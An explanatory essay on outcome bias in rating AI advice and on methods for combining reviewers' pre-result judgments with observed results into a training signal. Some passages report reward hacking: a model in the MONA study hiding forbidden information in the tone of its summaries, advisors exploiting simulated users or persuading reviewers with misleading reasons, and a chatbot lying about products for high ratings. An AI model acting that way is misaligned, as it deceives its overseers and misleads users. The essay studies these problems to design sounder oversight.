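In *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002), Clarkson, Emby and Watt tested instructions for people evaluating an auditor, who checks a company's accounts. A simple warning about outcome bias takes little effort to give, but it was only weakly effective. Instructions reduced the bias significantly when they stressed either that it was an error of reasoning or that the evaluation was a serious matter.

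Professional experience isn't enough protection either. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1997) found the bias among 157 American state judges. With one of the two remedies tested, judges who knew of a bad result gave about the same ratings as judges who hadn't learned the result.

Warnings can fail even when raters agree with them. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, people who said that results shouldn't count still rated successful decisions higher. In Nakayashiki's experiment with language models, similar instructions reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

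### Require raters to consult an AI model

A rater could also discuss the case with an AI model before answering. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company, ran an online experiment that tested 3,793 British and American adults on five scenarios, one of them about outcome bias (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025).

In that scenario, participants imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport. A very accurate app showed that 15% of drivers on the express route arrived late, compared with 11% on the industrial route. Participants read that they had taken the industrial route and that the passenger had either caught or missed the flight. They then chose a route for their next airport trip.

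Without AI help, the share of participants choosing the worse express route was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a smooth trip (about 65% versus 33%, as implied by BIT's regression results). Everyone had seen the odds, so showing them didn't prevent the effect.

Another group had to send at least one message to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 before answering, and the gap in that group was only 10 points. The gap was about 26 points when using the model was optional, and about 25 points with a version of the model that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers. Neither gap was clearly smaller than the one without AI.

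The successful version could recommend a route, so some participants may simply have followed it. If raters copied a model's verdict in the same way, a developer would be paying people to repeat the model's opinion. The model could also give bad advice. In a scenario about magazine subscriptions, consulting it made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look like a bargain.

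The requirement also made more people quit the survey. In the control group 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the model. The median time rose from about six minutes to almost ten. The people who quit differed from those who stayed; they were older on average, for example. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions about the people who quit, some of its results, including those on outcome bias, could shrink substantially or even reverse.

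The experiment also measured participants' next choice, not their rating of the last one. Someone could think the industrial route had been a sensible choice and still avoid it after a bad experience. The result is therefore encouraging for decisions about what to do next, but only indirect evidence that consulting a model would improve ratings.

### When raters react too little

Most of these remedies reduce the weight raters give to results. That is appropriate when raters already know everything relevant, but a result can also reveal a mistake. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgments of an auditor with what Bayes' rule implied from their own earlier beliefs. After a bad result, people overestimated the probability of negligence when the probability implied by Bayes' rule was fairly low, and underestimated it when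 that probability was fairly high. The underestimation is called reverse outcome bias.

According to *Judging Auditor Negligence* (Grenier, Peecher and Piercey, 2007), evaluators overestimate the probability of negligence when the correct figure is below about 40% and underestimate it when the figure is higher. Grenier and colleagues found that most earlier remedies reduced the overestimates but made the underestimates worse. For example, suppose a rater estimates a 25% chance of negligence when the correct figure is 15%, and a 60% chance in another case when it is 70%. A warning that lowers both estimates by 10 points corrects the first but doubles the error in the second. They also designed a remedy that reduced both errors, provided evaluators used it early.

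A general instruction to ignore results could protect an advisor that left out an important fact. It would be better to ask raters what the result revealed.

### A protocol for one piece of advice

Suppose an advisor recommends Long Shot, the plan with a 20% chance of gaining $3,000 and an 80% chance of losing $100. A reviewer sees the conversation, the terms that the user pasted into it and independently checked odds, but not the result. The form asks the reviewer:

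1. Which plan would you have recommended, and why?
2. How good was the advice, from 0 to 10, given what the advisor knew or should have checked?
3. How likely is each possible result?
4. Did the advisor leave out or misstate anything important?

The form locks these answers before revealing the result, then asks:

5. Did the result reveal a fact that the advisor knew or should have found? If so, what was it, and where could the advisor have found it?
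6. If it did, what rating would you give now, and why?

The user separately reports how satisfied they are with the result and whether they now want something different. These answers can inform later advice, but they don't change the reviewer's grade.

If the reviewer gives the advice 9 points and the user then loses $100, the rating stays at 9 because the loss was the most likely result and reveals no missing fact. This holds even if the user is unhappy.

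Now suppose the user loses $350 because the pasted terms included a $250 fee that both the advisor and the reviewer missed. The fee reduces Long Shot's expected value from $520 to $270, below Steady's $300. The reviewer names the fee in question 5 and lowers the rating to 3 because of it. The fee would have made the recommendation wrong even if the user had won.

The reviewer should answer the same questions when the advice turns out well. Otherwise the developer would discover the overlooked fee only when users lost money, and bad advice that worked by luck would keep its high rating.

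Hindsight bias could still affect question 5, so a second reviewer who doesn't know the result could judge whether a competent advisor would have mentioned the fact. This adds work, but only for cases in which the first reviewer names a fact.

A developer could test the protocol by showing two groups of reviewers the same advice, with a simulated win for one group and a simulated loss for the other. If neither ending reveals a new fact, the average final ratings should be about the same. The form should store the locked and revised ratings separately so the developer can decide later how to combine them.

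## How can judgments made before and after the result be combined?

A developer who has a locked rating and a later result for each piece of advice has to combine them into one training signal. At least five methods can do this, and they differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the reviewer's mistakes in the rating and the luck in the result.

### Weight the estimate and the result

Suppose an advisor recommends a refurbished phone instead of a new one. A reviewer estimates from prices and typical repair costs that this advice saves users $70 on average. One user saves only $20, because the battery fails and replacing it costs $50.

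The developer wants to know the true average saving. If e is the reviewer's estimate, x is the user's result and w is the weight on the result, then:

combined estimate = (1 − w) × e + w × x

Let σ_e be the standard deviation of the reviewer's error and σ_L the standard deviation of luck. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is (1 − w)²σ_e² + w²σ_L². It is smallest when:

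w = σ_e² / (σ_e² + σ_L²)

If σ_e is $10 and σ_L is $30, the weight on the result is 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.10, and the combined estimate is 0.9 × $70 + 0.1 × $20 = $65. Including the result with this weight reduces the typical error only from $10 to about $9.50. Giving the estimate and the result equal weight would raise the typical error to almost $16, which is worse than ignoring the result.

The weight is even smaller for a gamble. If a reviewer's estimate of Long Shot's expected value is typically off by $200, a single result should get a weight of only 2.5%, because luck has a standard deviation of $1,240. Starting from an estimate of $520, the combined figure would be $504 after a loss and $583 after a win, both well above Steady's $300.

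Results matter more when there are many of them and the reviewer makes the same mistake each time. Suppose 25 users buy similar phones, and the reviewer has underestimated how often these phones need repairs. If luck is independent across users, its standard deviation in the average result falls to $30 / √25 = $6, while that of the reviewer's error stays at $10. The weight on the average result is then 100 / (100 + 36) ≈ 0.74. If the 25 users saved $50 on average, the combined estimate is about $55. But if the reviewer had made an independent error in each case, those errors would cancel at the same rate as luck, and the weight would stay at 0.10.

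The formula assumes that the developer has no other information. A record of how much similar advice usually saves would be a third estimate and reduce the weight on the other two.

The reviewer's error is the hardest quantity to measure. A developer might estimate it from how much reviewers disagree, but this misses any mistake they all share. If every reviewer underestimates repairs by the same amount, they will agree closely, and the developer will give the results too little weight. The formula also fails if reviewers have seen the result, because their estimates already include some of the luck.

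### Subtract measured luck

Sometimes a developer can measure part of the luck and remove it. Poker researchers have developed this idea furthest, because the luck of the cards can leave even long matches inconclusive. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match of 80,000 hands between four professionals and a program called Claudico. The program lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

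Their method, also called AIVAT, adds a correction to the player's winnings for each chance event:

correction = average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it

Suppose the next card has a one in four chance of being favourable. The researchers estimate that a favourable card is worth 40 chips to the player and any other card is worth nothing, so the average card is worth 10. After a favourable card they subtract 30 chips from the player's result, and after any other card they add 10. The average correction is 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0.

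The correction would still average zero if a favourable card were really worth 60 chips, because the probabilities of the cards are known exactly. A poor estimate of a card's value removes less luck but doesn't favour either player, so the corrected result is unbiased. Burch and colleagues point out that players therefore can't improve their expected score by adapting their play to the method, which would be valuable in a training signal.

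AIVAT also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the researchers know, and averages over the other hands that player might have held. In tests on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it reduced the standard deviation by about 68%, so researchers could reach the same conclusion with a tenth of the hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that the poker program Pluribus lost money overall in an experiment against human players, but that AIVAT showed it had played at a superhuman level.

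Kim and Sandholm also show that the method can give false results if the value estimates are chosen after the results are known. Using 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment, they picked the estimates that made the corrected results vary least. All 14 players then appeared to have won at least 20 times what poker players consider an immense rate, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Other estimates made the same hands appear to prove either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. The researchers conclude that the estimates must be fixed before anyone sees the results. The same rule should apply to a reviewer's estimates of how much luck affected a piece of advice.

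For most advice, nobody knows the odds as exactly as in a card game. Suppose a reviewer believes that Long Shot has a 30% chance of winning, when the true figure is 20%. The reviewer's expected value is 0.3 × $3,000 − 0.7 × $100 = $830. If the reviewer treats the whole difference between the result and this figure as luck, the corrected results are:

After a win: $3,000 − ($3,000 − $830) = $830

After a loss: −$100 − (−$100 − $830) = $830

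The result no longer affects the answer, and the developer gets back the reviewer's estimate, including its $310 error. With the true odds, the same calculation would give $520 both times, but the developer could have calculated that before seeing a result.

Subtraction is therefore most useful when a developer can measure one source of luck separately and the rest of the result is still informative. Relative performance pay, which rewards managers for doing better than comparable firms or the market, uses this idea. If x is a fund's return, m is the market's return and μ is the return expected from the market beforehand, then:

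adjusted return = x − c × (m − μ)

The constant c measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. The best c leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the fund's and the market's returns. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36%, so 36 adjusted results are about as informative as 100 raw ones. The adjustment also removes much of the bad luck that users share in a market crash, which averaging can't do.

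But the developer has to estimate μ, and an error can favour one type of advice over another. Suppose a share fund and the market both return 5% a year on average, and cash returns 2%. If the developer assumes the market averages 8%, the fund's adjusted return will average 8%, which makes shares look better than they are. If the developer subtracts the market's whole return, the fund will average zero and look worse than cash.

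Researchers have also tried to separate skill from luck during training. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use later events to predict how well an attempt would have gone anyway, and credit the action with the difference between the actual result and that prediction. To avoid bias, the information about later events must not reveal which action the model took. A market index would roughly meet this condition for an advisor with few users, but the user's bank balance wouldn't, because it depends on the advice. Subtracting its effect would remove some of what the developer wants to measure.

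How to combine judgments made before and after the result is still an open research problem. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small test in which a model's first choice leads to one of two branches. On one branch the last choice determines the reward, and on the other a coin flip does. A correct method should give the last choice no credit on the coin-flip branch. None of the prominent earlier methods they tested assigned all the credit correctly. Their own method did, by working out what would have happened if the model had acted differently and other chance events had stayed the same. They tested it in small artificial environments, where a computer can replay events in this way.

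### Average over many simulated results

A developer with a good simulator doesn't have to rely on the one result that happened. The developer can run the same recommendation many times and use the average as its score. If the simulated results are independent, the typical squared error after k runs is:

(simulator's error in the expected value)² + σ_L² / k

More runs reduce only the second term. After 1,000 runs of Long Shot, luck typically moves the average by $1,240 / √1,000 ≈ $39, small compared with Long Shot's $220 advantage over Steady. But if the simulator gives Long Shot a 10% chance of winning, the average will settle at $210, and the developer will wrongly prefer Steady. Long Shot's expected value is $3,100 × p − $100, where p is the chance of winning, so the ranking reverses if the simulator sets p below about 12.9%, an error of just over seven percentage points.

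The method therefore replaces luck with the simulator's error, which can be worse. Luck varies from case to case and tends to average out, but a simulator that overrates long shots does so every time, so training will teach the advisor to recommend them. Liang and colleagues kept the conversation out of the simulator's input, which prevents false promises from affecting the simulation but doesn't stop an advisor from learning which products the simulator overrates.

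A trained model can also exploit the simulated user. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. In one test, a model wrote summaries, and a second model that received no further training used them to make decisions. When the reward depended on those decisions, the first model learned to hide forbidden information in the tone of its summaries. An advisor could similarly learn which phrases push a simulated user towards choices that the simulator rewards.

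### Score the advisor's probabilities

A developer can ask the advisor how likely each result is and score the answer against what happened, instead of asking whether the advice worked. The forecasting experiments described earlier trained their models this way.

With the Brier score, an advisor that states a probability q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the advisor believes that the probability is p, it expects a penalty of:

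p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when the advisor states its true belief and positive otherwise, so the advisor minimizes its expected penalty by being honest. The second term comes from luck, and the advisor can't change it by stating a different probability. For example, an advisor that gives Long Shot its true 20% chance of winning has an expected penalty of 0.16. Stating 0% would raise this to 0.20, and stating 50% would raise it to 0.25. An advisor that states 0% gets a better score than the honest advisor whenever Long Shot loses, but a much worse one when it wins.

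Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this score with a reward for correct answers. Their model answered a question and stated its confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was:

c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model's stated confidence is also p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the reward for correctness, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p). A sensible answer with a 60% chance of being correct would then average −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would get zero, the highest possible score. The logarithmic score has this problem even when the reward for correctness is included, because an answer with a 50% chance of being correct,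 given with 50% confidence, would average −0.19, still less than a deliberately wrong one.

Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Calibration error was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with training on correctness alone, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% versus 63.0%). Asking the model trained on correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34. On six other sets of questions, the new reward reduced calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

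But good probabilities don't guarantee good advice. An advisor could correctly state that Frequent Winner makes money 60% of the time and Long Shot 20%, then recommend Frequent Winner because it wins more often. The Brier score wouldn't penalize that recommendation. Adding a reward for success doesn't fix this. If "correct" meant that the user made money, the expected rewards would be 1 for Steady, 0.36 for Frequent Winner and 0.04 for Long Shot, so the advisor would again learn to avoid the best plan.

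Scoring only the plan that the user follows creates two more problems. Predictable plans have smaller penalties, so an advisor could improve its score by steering users towards Steady. It could also lie about the alternatives, for example by claiming that Long Shot has a 5% chance of winning, which would make its expected value only $55. If the user then chooses Steady, the claim is never tested. A developer could reduce both problems by scoring the advisor's probabilities for every option whose result is public, such as the prices of several shares.

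Even an advisor with accurate beliefs about every option may choose badly. Xu and colleagues note that the M6 forecasting competition showed a gap between predictive skill and profitable decisions. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) found a similar gap in language models. They had four models manage an electronics importer's stock through 50 simulated half-years. Each week, a model read noisy reports on things like demand, freight prices and port delays, wrote an assessment of what was happening, and placed an order.

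The models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 did worse on average than a simple rule that ignored every warning sign. In one case, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure, then paid for air freight, locked in freight rates and ordered far too much. The closure ended after two weeks, but the extra costs continued. Claude Sonnet 5, which beat the rule on average, made the opposite mistake in another case. It identified congestion at a port but counted the goods stuck there as available stock, and ran out. The experiment shows that a correct diagnosis can lead to a costly decision, but it doesn't test the Brier score directly, because naming a problem is easier than giving it an accurate probability.

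### Use results to correct the reviewers

The last method uses results to improve the judges instead of grading each piece of advice. A developer would:

1. Have reviewers estimate the value of each recommendation, and lock the estimates before revealing any results.
2. Group similar recommendations and wait for their results.
3. Compare the average estimate in each group with the average result.
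4. Use the difference to retrain the reviewers or adjust their future estimates.
5. Train the advisor only on the corrected ex-ante judgments.

In the phone example, reviewers estimated a saving of $70, and 25 users saved $50 on average. Some of the $20 gap may be luck, so the developer multiplies it by the weight of 0.74 and lowers future estimates for similar phones by about $15. With 400 results, the standard deviation of the average due to luck would be only $1.50, and the developer could lower the estimates by 98% of the gap.

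The advice that led to the failed battery isn't rated lower because the battery failed. That user's result affects only the correction for later cases. If luck raises or lowers one user's saving by $30, the correction changes by less than a dollar. The advisor still gets some information about outcomes, but as an average over many people.

Long Shot would take longer. If reviewers' estimates of its expected value typically share an error of $200, the developer would need about 107 results before giving their average the same weight of 0.74. The results must also come from a fair sample of users, or the developer will change estimates that were right.

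Reviewers may also need a standard for how good a decision could have been. Using the best choice in hindsight would be unfair, because whenever Long Shot lost, reviewers would fault the advisor for not recommending Steady.

Deb and Krishnan built a fairer benchmark: a program that sees only the reports the language model sees. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden problem, samples about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in all of them and takes the cheapest. The simulated world also gives every decision maker exactly the same shocks, so nobody gets an easier half-year. The researchers then calculate:

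skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of benchmark)

A skill score of 0 means doing as well as the rule that ignores warning signs, and 1 means doing as well as the benchmark. In one half-year the rule cost $9,101, the benchmark $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the rule, Claude saved $562 and the benchmark saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 562 / 2,169, or about 0.26. Average scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

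The benchmark uses the true probabilities of problems starting and ending, while the language models get only a description in words, an advantage that Deb and Krishnan disclose. Models still beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs. A developer of a real advisor couldn't replay the housing market with the same shocks, but could record what a fixed rule would have recommended from the same conversation and compare it with the advisor's recommendation over the same period.

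### Does judging beforehand reward persuasion?

The main objection to training on judgments made before the result is that an advisor can earn high ratings with convincing reasons instead of good advice. The shopping chatbot described earlier got almost perfect ratings by lying about products. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, MONA, has the same weakness. It trains a model on an overseer's opinion of each action and never on what happens afterwards, so the model has an incentive to make the overseer expect a good result. Letting the model explain its actions can make the problem worse.

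Using results to correct reviewers' estimates partly addresses the problem of persuasion that doesn't help users. If an advisor persuades reviewers that its phones save users $70 when they actually save $50, the results will eventually reveal the gap, and later estimates for those phones will fall. The advisor would then no longer benefit from that persuasion.

This works only if the developer groups the cases well. Suppose half of the recommendations in a group come with exaggerated reasons that add $20 to the reviewers' estimates. The average gap is $10, so a full correction lowers every estimate by $10. The estimates are then $10 too high for the exaggerated advice and $10 too low for the honest advice, so exaggeration still gives the same $20 advantage.

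A developer could test for this by showing the advisor's reasons to a random half of the reviewers, while the others see only the options and independently checked facts. If the reviewers who read the reasons overestimated savings by $20 more than the others did, the reasons were misleading them. If they predicted results better, the reasons contained useful information and the developer should keep showing them. A new form of persuasion would still mislead reviewers until enough results arrived, which could take years for advice about pensions or careers.

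Farquhar and colleagues would probably object to using the results at all. They argue that the more an overseer's approval depends on outcomes, the more easily a model can learn harmful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In their example, an overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice that a model is cheating successfully and bet on its success, and the overseer would then reward the cheating without knowing why it worked. Reviewers who learn from results could make the same mistake if they notice that a certain kind of advice does well and start to approve of it without asking whether it works by deceiving someone. Requiring reviewers to explain each change in their standards would reduce this risk but not remove it.

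Judging only beforehand has a drawback too. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Reviewers judging it beforehand would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for future systems that people can't reliably supervise, but they don't recommend MONA for current ones. For ordinary advice, where the danger is smaller and reviewers' errors are common, using averaged results to correct reviewers seems a reasonable compromise. But neither *MONA* nor *STOCKTAKE* tests that combination.

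### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer must know | Bias that remains | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Typical size of the reviewer's error and of luck | Most of the reviewer's error after one result; less after many | One result adds little; 25 similar ones add a lot in the phone example |
| Subtracting luck | The odds of chance events, or the expected return of a benchmark | None if these are exact; otherwise the error in them | About a tenth as many results in AIVAT's poker tests |
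| Averaging simulated results | How the world responds to each recommendation | The simulator's errors, which the advisor can exploit | Many simulated results, plus real ones to check the simulator |
| Scoring probabilities | Whether a clearly defined event happened | None in the incentive to be honest, but the choice itself goes unscored | Thousands of events in the experiments so far |
| Correcting reviewers | Locked estimates and a fair sample of later results | Errors that differ within a group, and new forms of persuasion | Dozens of results per group, or over 100 for a gamble like Long Shot |

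A developer can also combine several of these methods. Suppose reviewers rate investment advice, luck has a standard deviation of $30 per case, and the results correlate 0.8 with the market. Subtracting the market's effect reduces the standard deviation to $18, so the developer needs nine results instead of 25 to correct the reviewers with the same precision.
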